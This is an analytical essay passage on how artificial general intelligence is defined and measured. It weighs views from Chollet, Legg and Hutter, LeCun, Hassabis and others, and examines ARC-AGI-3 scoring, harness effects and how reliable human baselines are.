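Legg and Hutter also point out that an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. They wanted an absolute scale for machines, because some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others and the typical machine keeps improving. The human example is therefore a good place to start thinking about general intelligence, but it should not set the limits of the definition.

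### A range of tasks we understand

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argued in 2019 that intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over such a range, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how much the new tasks differ from that practice. Asking how intelligent something is without specifying a range is like asking how well a vehicle travels without saying whether it will be on a road or a lake.

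Chollet thinks that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense. He points out that people are good at sketching the shortest round trip through a set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are mathematically similar, but people have had far more use for short routes than for long ones.

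*The Relativity of AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A range that includes every possible task includes working out whether any given program will ever stop running, which no algorithm can do in every case. If we narrow the range until success is possible, "general" just means competent within that range, and whether a system qualifies depends mostly on the range we chose. On this account, calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use.

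So we need a range. The human one is attractive because we know how to set human tasks, can usually tell whether a machine has succeeded at them, and want many of them done. Chollet concluded that researchers "should benchmark progress specifically against human intelligence".

The range of human abilities used to define AGI keeps changing. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". As robots kept struggling to handle objects, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and narrowed to cognitive ones, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Human skills have also grown. The cognitive scientist Gary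 Lupyan notes that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which nobody could have expected of people a few hundred years ago.

A more serious problem is that even if we agreed on a list of tasks, we still wouldn't know how well a system has to do them. Chollet's argument about scope supports using the range of tasks humans can do, but it doesn't support requiring human-level performance on them.

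### Doing people's jobs

One argument that does explain why the *standard* should be human is based on work. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would need at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely. Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily do, but later required only the ability to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did.

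Muehlhauser suggests turning Nilsson's employment test into a list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's license. He admits this is a bit unfair, because he doubts any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. Many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them, but only if they had an entire lifetime to train for each one. The test therefore compares AI with a whole workforce, though Nilsson presented it as a test of "human-level" intelligence.

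OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Scientific American). Such systems must do better than humans, not just match them, but only at most of this work, which might be less than Nilsson's full list would require. "Autonomous" excludes tools that need constant direction. "Economically valuable" excludes many things that humans do well but aren't paid for, such as bringing up their own children.

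Human-level definitions identify an important threshold. An employer deciding whether to replace a person with a machine has to compare the two, so human performance is the natural benchmark. Anyone worried about unemployment, or about who will control an economy that no longer needs workers, has good reason to care when machines reach that level.

But this is a reason to track how much human work machines can replace, which may not match how general they are. Nilsson wrote of "programs" and OpenAI writes of "systems", both in the plural, so a large collection of specialized systems might satisfy either definition. If Eric Drexler is right that developers can automate most work one task at a time, machines could do most jobs without any of them being general. A machine as versatile as a ten-year-old child, on the other hand, would be a remarkable general intelligence, but very few companies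 would use it in place of an employee. The argument from work justifies having a term for AI that can do human jobs, but it gives no reason to think that this term means the same thing as "general intelligence".

### A threshold in the human mind

On all three arguments so far, human level is a matter of convenience. The physicist David Deutsch makes a much more ambitious case in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he argues that people are "universal explainers". They can create new explanations and, with enough time and memory, could understand anything that can be explained.

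Deutsch compares minds to computers. A simple calculator can do only the operations its makers wired into it. But once a machine has a small set of basic instructions and enough memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run. Beyond that point, computers differ only in speed and storage. Deutsch thinks human minds made a similar jump. If he is right, human level isn't arbitrary, because a superintelligence would think faster and remember more than us but couldn't understand anything permanently beyond us.

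Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argues that a general system's architecture is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He also said that human brains and today's large AI models are both approximate Turing machines.

However, even a very simple system can be able to run any program. BF, the tiny language behind Legg and Veness's test, is universal in this sense. A home computer from 1985 with unlimited storage could run any AI program that anyone will ever write, though extremely slowly. Nobody would call that computer intelligent as sold, because it lacks the right program. Intelligence has much more to do with finding good programs than with being able to run them.

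Deutsch would accept this, because he thinks creating explanations is a further ability that nobody yet knows how to program. But then the computer analogy gives his argument much less support. Mathematicians can prove that a universal computer can imitate any other computer, but nobody has a comparable proof that a mind that can explain some things can explain everything. That humans have never met an explanation they couldn't grasp is weak evidence, since they might not recognize one.

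Even if there is a threshold, it could be far below ordinary human performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas suggested to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it can take on an open-ended set of other tasks. If that is the threshold, early language models had already crossed it, and it would again be separate from human level.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Hassabis was replying to LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's leading AI researcher. On December 15, 2025, LeCun appeared in *EP20* of The Information Bottleneck, a podcast that Shwartz-Ziv co-hosts, and said, "There is no such thing as general intelligence." He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are highly specialized and their apparent generality is "simply an illusion". His main example was chess, at which "we suck" because a player has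 to explore a branching tree of possible moves and human memory is too small to hold much of it.

Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system needs some specialization toward what it has to learn, but he considered the brain "extremely general" because of what it could learn in principle. As for chess, he found it amazing that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented it at all, along with everything from science to the 747.

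Goldfeder and colleagues developed LeCun's side of the argument in 2026. They distinguish two things people mean when they call humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. They reply that this adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that humans can specialize in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They respond with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is at the limit of what human training can achieve, yet a program that plays much better isn't particularly hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess.

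This is a fair point about the level of human ability, and a useful correction for anyone who thinks human experts are close to the best possible performance. It is much weaker evidence about breadth. To show that humans aren't general, LeCun and his coauthors would need many tasks that we can't learn at all. They mention echolocation, but some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes.

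They also say that humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks that we evolved to handle. Hassabis's remark about the 747 is a strong reply to this, because our ancestors didn't need calculus or aircraft engineering. If these fall within the range we evolved for, that range is enormous, and calling humans "specialized" says little about them. If they fall outside it, humans can learn important things that evolution never prepared them for, which is roughly what people mean by calling them general.

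LeCun also has a mathematical argument. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A visual judgment such as "Is there a cat?" assigns a yes or a no to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible judgments. If the brain has 100 trillion connections, each described by 32 bits, it has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible configurations. The exponent for the brain has 16 digits, while the exponent for the possible judgments has more than 300,000. Humans can therefore make only a vanishingly small fraction of the judgments that are possible in theory.

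The arithmetic is correct, but even a computer built from all the matter on Earth wouldn't do noticeably better, so we can't use the count to distinguish a human from Deep Blue. Also, nearly all of the missing judgments are patternless lists of yeses and noes that nobody would ever have a use for.

Both sides therefore use a standard too extreme to be useful. An old home computer counts as general if we allow unlimited time and memory, as Hassabis does, while no system is general if we count every possible function. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that limits on memory, time and attention matter, but it is more sensible to ask how many worthwhile things a system can learn within realistic limits. By that standard, humans are far more general than any other animal.

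Some of the dispute is also about vocabulary. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports that LeCun said "I hate that term" about "artificial general intelligence" and proposed "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead. The LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes his expectation that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", and most people would call such machines AGI.

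The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities get in each other's way. Young children's minds change fast, for example, which lets them learn quickly and flexibly but also makes them poor long-term planners.

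If Gopnik is right about these trade-offs, no mind can be the best at everything. Minds could still be good enough at a great many things, and some could be much broader than others. Her denial is easy to confuse with Lupyan's doubts about the "g factor", the single underlying ability that many psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. That dispute is about why people's scores rise and fall together, and a species could be very versatile even if no such factor existed.

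### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Much of the argument over generality draws on a 1997 proof by David Wolpert and William Macready that all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Similar theorems cover learning and prediction. These results are called "no free lunch" theorems because a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

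In a small example, three lamps light up or stay dark, one after another. A player sees the first two and guesses the third. A player using the "copy" rule guesses that the third lamp will match the second, and one using the "switch" rule guesses that it will differ.

| The three lamps | Copy | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | right | wrong |
| on, on, off | wrong | right |
| on, off, on | wrong | right |
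| on, off, off | right | wrong |
| off, on, on | right | wrong |
| off, on, off | wrong | right |
| off, off, on | wrong | right |
| off, off, off | right | wrong |

Each rule is right four times out of eight, and no other rule could do better. Whatever the first two lamps do, two sequences remain possible, one ending in "on" and one in "off", and any guess is right for exactly one of them. Even after watching a thousand lamps light up in a row, a player would find that half of the remaining sequences continue with "on" and half with "off". Counting every sequence equally is the same as assuming that a fair coin toss decides each lamp, so there is nothing to learn from earlier lamps and good learners have no advantage.

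Suppose instead that the sequences are not equally likely. Let "on, on, on" and "off, off, off" each have probability 1/4, and the other six 1/12 each. The copy rule is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the switch rule with probability 1/3. If the two alternating sequences had the larger probabilities instead, the switch rule would be right with probability 2/3 and the copy rule with probability 1/3. One learner can be better than another only in a world with some structure, and which learner is better depends on that structure.

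### Three conclusions people draw from it

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against universal intelligence. They say that because no single strategy works best for every problem, a definition that covers everything computable describes something infeasible. But the theorem assumes equal weights, and Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments unequally, as in the second version of the lamp game, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. People can still dispute the weights, which depend on the choice of reference machine.

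The critics also have a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the weights: if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets nothing. But a learner doesn't have to divide its effort this way. The copy rule works in all of the infinitely many worlds where things tend to stay as they are, and following it takes no more energy than if there were only one such world. Nobody will ever build a machine with the highest possible universal intelligence, but we can still use the scale to compare machines, just as we can compare the speeds of two cars although neither will reach the speed of light.

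Goldfeder and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter in support, saying they found human intelligence "far too limited" to serve as the definition. In the original, that phrase describes the habit of calling machines intelligent only when they behave as humans do. Legg and Hutter did, however, say that humans might not score very highly on their measure. People would spot the patterns in very simple environments, but it is hard to know how well they would do in more complicated ones, because much of the human brain specializes in processing information from the senses, and a stream of arbitrary symbols would make little use of it. Some learning algorithms might do better.

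Legg and Hutter offered this as a question for experiments to settle. If a simple algorithm did outscore humans, LeCun could cite the result as support for his view that human generality is an illusion. Someone sure that humans are the best example of general intelligence could reply that the test must be measuring something else.

Chollet instead concludes from the theorem that we should measure intelligence over a human range of tasks. The theorem does show that any useful measure has to favor some tasks over others, since no learner is better than any other across all possible tasks counted equally. But it gives no reason to favor human ones. We could weight tasks by simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do, or by how often they come up in the physical world. Chollet's choice has to be justified by the practical advantages of human tasks, which are considerable.

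Goldfeder and colleagues' most sweeping conclusion is that generality doesn't exist. They have ruled out definitions that include all tasks, and they hold that any definition restricted to a subset of tasks can't truly be general, which leaves no possible definition. This follows only if "general" means "good at literally everything", and nobody uses the word that way, since a general store, for example, doesn't sell everything. Under the theorem, a human, a chess program and a rule that guesses at random all have the same average score, so by this standard they would be equally general.

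The theorem also has less bearing on real machines than its name suggests, because real tasks have a lot in common. Medicine, plumbing and chess tournaments all take place in the same universe, where objects persist, causes come before effects and similar things tend to behave similarly. A learner that exploits these regularities will perform poorly in worlds where they don't hold, but this doesn't matter in practice because nobody lives in those worlds.

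### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues also sort definitions along two axes. The first is whether a system can *do* tasks or can *learn* to do them. The second is the range of tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Some definitions in this debate fit their scheme as follows.

| Definition | Learn or do? | Range of tasks |
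|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do | Anything computable |
| Hassabis: "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Do | Cognitive tasks humans can do |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Most economically valuable human work |
| Chollet | Learn | A stated range, preferably human |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Learn | Anything humans can do, plus other useful tasks |

The scheme is helpful but unfair to Legg and Hutter. In their formula, an agent starts out knowing nothing about its environment and collects rewards as it learns, so a slow learner scores lower. This makes it hard to separate what an agent can "do" from what it can "learn".

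Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. An SAI can adapt until it exceeds humans at any task they can do, and it can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. This has advantages over a checklist, because nobody could finish testing every skill separately, and a system that learns quickly will cope with tasks that weren't on anyone's list. SAI also includes abilities that a purely human range leaves out, such as finding patterns in data with thousands of dimensions.

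They expect specialized systems to get there first. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made its large gains by concentrating on that problem. Training one system on several tasks can also worsen its performance when the tasks compete for its capacity, an effect researchers call negative transfer. So they think we shouldn't want the same AI to predict protein structures and fold laundry. This empirical argument is better than the appeal to no free lunch. But they allow an exception for a system that develops specialized parts internally and sends each task to the right one. From the outside, such a system would be a single agent that could do both tasks, and Legg and Hutter would count it as more general than either specialist.

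Goldfeder and colleagues require a good definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and SAI has trouble with all three. A system that could learn to beat humans at *any* human task would be at least as hard to build as most versions of AGI, and harder than the charter's version, which only has to do most paid work. It would also have a very general ability to learn, although SAI was meant to give up on generality. And its speed of learning depends on which tasks we test. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but leave others to define that word, so somebody still has to choose the range of tasks and their weights.

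The definition of SAI still depends on a comparison with humans. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's advice to measure progress against human intelligence, but they define their own goal as exceeding humans. They don't specify whether a system must exceed most humans, like a chess program that beats a casual player, or all of them, like one that beats Carlsen.

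## Which humans are the standard, and how are they tested?

"Human-level" can mean the level of a typical adult, an educated adult, a skilled worker, the best living expert or humanity as a whole. The choice can change whether a system qualifies. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 adults can write software, and an AI programs better than the 900 who can't and the weakest 20 of those who can. The AI outperforms 92% of adults but only 20% of programmers.

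AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, describes human-level AI as AI that can do approximately everything a human can. It lists questions this leaves open, such as whether machines count as human-level if they have replaced all hairdressers by giving slightly worse haircuts for much less money. If they don't count, machines could replace everyone without AI ever reaching human level, but if they do, it is hard to say how much worse the haircuts could get and still count.

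AI Impacts used a stricter standard in its 2016 and 2022 surveys, asking experts when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Like Nilsson's employment test, this standard compares AI with the whole workforce. Other researchers have tried to specify a reference group and a way to test AI against it.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single human level with a scale. They rate how general a system is separately from how well it performs. Most of the performance levels are defined as percentiles among adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

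| Level | Performance required | Narrow example (2023) | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early language program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
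| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" was the level closest to what many people had meant by AGI. To reach it, a system must perform at the "Competent" level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They did not specify the tasks, or what share of them counts as "most".

Comparing systems only with skilled people rules out easy wins, such as programming better than people who have never programmed. But it also makes "Competent" much more demanding than it sounds. If the tasks include professional work, a system has to match the median lawyer at law, the median accountant at accounting and the median translator at translation, which no individual person comes close to doing.

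In 2026, DeepMind published a cognitive framework that partly supplies the missing list. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. DeepMind proposes giving people and machines the same tasks, with the human scores coming from a representative sample of adults. The 2023 scale uses skilled adults instead, so the same system could rank higher under the new framework.

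### A well-educated adult in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of their cognitive abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and analyzing which scores rise and fall together. Most of the major individually administered intelligence tests now follow this theory.

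The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | Example of what a system must do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Know what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understand a passage and write clearly | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
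| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Hold a short list in mind and update it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learn something new and keep it | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts fluently without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Notice what is wrong with a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognize speech and keep a beat | 0% | 6% |
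| Speed | React, read and compare quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain is divided into weighted parts. In general knowledge, for instance, common sense, science, social science, history and culture count for 2% each. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the kinds of task in detail but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition harder to game and slower to go out of date, though two careful testers could reach different scores.

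The totals also depend on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to reward breadth. GPT-5 scored 57%, but it would have scored 63% if they had left out long-term memory storage and 52% if they had counted it twice. Its score therefore doesn't mean that it had 57% of a person's intelligence. The breakdown by domain is more informative, because it shows that GPT-5 had improved a great deal at mathematics and reasoning but still couldn't store new memories.

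In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so its score is a poor guide to current systems.

### Using human tests on machines

Legg and Hutter raised a more basic problem with this approach in 2007. Tests designed for people assume that the test-taker is not just a collection of programs written for those tests. When a person completes number sequences well, psychologists can infer something about how they will handle other problems, because human abilities tend to correlate. The inference fails for a machine built to complete number sequences. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than a thousand lines that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests but could do nothing else.

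Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by testing many narrow abilities separately, so they don't have to infer one from another. Testers can also always write new questions. A system that passed everything on their list would be useful and versatile even if it consisted of separate programs. But the list of abilities is finite and public, so developers could build a component for each item. Muehlhauser's "Kludge AI" could in principle score 100% and then fail at something not on the list.

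The first two ARC benchmarks, which François Chollet designed to resist memorization, had a modern version of this problem. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The official test tasks are secret, but a developer can generate millions of similar ones, check the answers automatically and train a model on the successful solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving a task. Those are the correct ARC color codes, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or linked the numbers to colors.

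### Learning a game without instructions

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games launched in March 2026. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. AI models are told in the prompt that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning.

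The games rely only on ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game starts with an easy level that works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers also tried to make the games different from one another, using a check that resembles Kolmogorov complexity. They looked for a single program that could solve two games and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games probably had too much in common. Only 25 of the games are public, and these are easier than the rest. Commercial models are tested on 55 hidden games, and the foundation reserves another 55 for its annual competition.

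To set the human standard, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a testing center in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They got one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

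ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the games are "100% solvable by humans". That is true of the participants as a group, but not of the typical participant. In ARC Prize's released counts for the public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and most players failed in 15 of the 25 games. All ten players of one game finished it, while only two of the 14 players of another did.

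### How the scoring works

An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a* actions, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)². An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The squaring is meant to penalize agents that try everything until something works.

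Later levels count for more. In the paper's five-level example, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. Suppose the baseline is ten actions on every level, and an agent takes 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 25% and 0%, so its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0)/15, or about 32%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for a slow level but not for an unfinished one.

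The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median player because one lucky choice early in a level could set a standard that nobody else could reasonably meet. The change makes a large difference to the score of an agent near human level. Suppose the second-best player needs 20 actions, the median player needs 30 and the agent needs 25. The agent scores 64% under the old rule and more than 100% under the new one. ARC Prize found that its scoring changes raised results by only about half a percentage point, but the leading models were scoring below 1% at the time.

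ARC Prize's median also covers only the players who completed the level, so on a hard final level the baseline comes from the most successful players. In one public game, only two of 12 players completed the last level. An agent that matches the baseline there does considerably better than the typical participant.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.50%. Part of the gap between AI and humans came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what it can see and remember.

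The foundation had good reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses, because a high score with a specialized harness may reflect the intelligence of whoever designed the harness. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens. Models using it scored about 99% on the public games, but those are the easy ones, and developers can study them in advance.

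OpenAI identified a different problem in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games, which puzzled the company because the model had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to memory loss. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not why it had made those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared too.

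OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between turns and compressed old material instead of deleting it, so the model no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. According to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, its score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to a sixth of the previous amount.

ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features, which preserve the model's reasoning between moves and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

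Those are the best scores from each condition, and they come from different reasoning settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter and 98.6% with it, so the adapter accounts for about 36 percentage points. It also cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000.

Constantin (2026) argues, as her title puts it, that *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. She is right that the adapter made a large difference, but it contains no hints about the games, and the reasoning it preserves is Astra's own. The human players also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so testing Astra with the adapter seems closer to the conditions they played under. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and it shows how much Astra loses when it has to rely on written notes.

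Newer models show the same pattern. The table gives their scores as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports them.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Much smaller systems have also done well in the foundation's competition, which requires entries to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that used an open model on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agent kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the hypotheses it had ruled out, so it too depended on a good memory.

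### Why a perfect score isn't proof of AGI

These results are strong evidence that AI can now learn unfamiliar games efficiently. ARC Prize found that Astra, with the adapter, wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play, so it didn't win by trial and error.

But to count as AGI by the foundation's definition, a system must be able to learn every skill that people can, and just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 covers a small sample of those skills. Its games take most people a few minutes, have a definite end and involve no language, other players or physical work. AI systems that failed at them showed that AI still lacked something ordinary people have. Passing removes that evidence, but a system that passes could still lack other abilities that people have.

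Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's coauthors, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also notes that outsiders don't know how robust Astra's modeling ability is. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games since March, as the foundation suspects they did with its earlier tests. Such training would weaken the evidence even if nobody cheated, because the test measures adaptation only to the extent that the games are new.

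The foundation's approach is to keep building new tests for as long as it can find tasks that people can do and AI can't. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. This is a reasonable way to look for gaps, though critics will say that the foundation has changed the standard. The foundation openly calls the gap between AI and humans a moving target. Its method can show that AGI hasn't arrived, but doesn't provide a clear point at which to announce that AGI has arrived.

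### How good are the human baselines?

All these comparisons depend on the human scores, which often get less attention than the AI scores. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used in AI evaluations and argued that they need to be much more rigorous and better documented. Small samples are a common weakness. Who took part, what they were paid and which tools they could use also matter.

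Early estimates of human performance on the original ARC benchmark came from only some of its tasks. *H-ARC* (2024) tested 1,729 people across all 800 public tasks. Participants averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the harder evaluation tasks, but 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person. Human performance could therefore be accurately reported as 64% or as nearly 100%, depending on whether it means the average participant's score or the share of tasks that at least one participant solved.

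Human baselines can also be poorly documented. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that ARC Prize's website gives an average human score of 60% on the second benchmark without making clear which tasks the score covers. The website also appears to describe the participants in one place as "STEM Professionals", while the later ARC-AGI-3 paper calls them untrained. It is therefore unclear whether an AI that scores 65% has outperformed the average person.

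ARC-AGI-3 has a better human baseline than most benchmarks, but its payments to participants could have affected the results. A $5 bonus is a weak reason to keep struggling with a frustrating game when you could try another. Some participants rushed through the games looking for easy ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions. In the remaining sessions, the median unsuccessful attempt still lasted only 5.9 minutes, far short of the time limit. Many players probably gave up on games they could have solved, so the 42% completion rate likely understates what people can do.

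The bonus also depended only on finishing a game, so players had no financial reason to use few moves and may have clicked more than they needed to. Astra took fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, but we don't know how high that figure would be against people paid to be efficient. A small follow-up study with a bonus for short solutions could help settle this.

Tools are harder to equalize. The human players had no outside help. The foundation doesn't give the models any tools either, but it can't see whether a company's system uses some internally. A person who can use a computer to write a program that searches for solutions might be the fairest opponent for an AI that can do the same. For other purposes, such as studying how people learn, the unaided person is the right comparison.

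The choice of games raises the opposite concern, because the foundation discarded or revised any game that too few people could solve but kept games that machines found hard. The test therefore covers things that come easily to humans, and a machine with equally broad but very different abilities would be at a disadvantage. This makes Astra's high score more impressive, but it also makes the low scores in March weaker evidence of a lack of generality than they appeared.

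### Definitions that most people would fail

Some standards for AGI are so high that hardly any humans would meet them. AGI Society describes a ten-task test by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which success at eight tasks counts as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. A system can skip only two tasks, so it has to manage at least one of those three.

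Even Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult is an idealization. They say they want to test abilities that educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. But their sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Plenty of people with university degrees would miss all three. A deaf person would also lose most of the points for auditory processing, and a blind person most of those for visual processing.

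A person can score close to zero on one part of Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and still have general intelligence. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on IQ tests. He would have scored close to zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did, and so could not have reached 100% on the scale.

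Defenders can reply that they are setting a target for machines, not deciding which people are intelligent. An employer or a government may have good reasons to ask when AI will match a healthy, educated adult in every domain, or a whole profession at its own work. This reply holds if the score measures how close a machine is to a chosen group of people, but not if a score below 100% is taken to mean "not generally intelligent", because most of the people who inspired the definition would then fail to meet it.

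## What if a system is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others?

A system with such an uneven profile has no single level to compare with a human's. Whether it counts as human-level depends on the rule used to combine its strengths and weaknesses, and sensible rules can differ by years on when systems reach that level. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, while the best models still fell short of what one research group expects from its own employees.

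### An equal that never arrives

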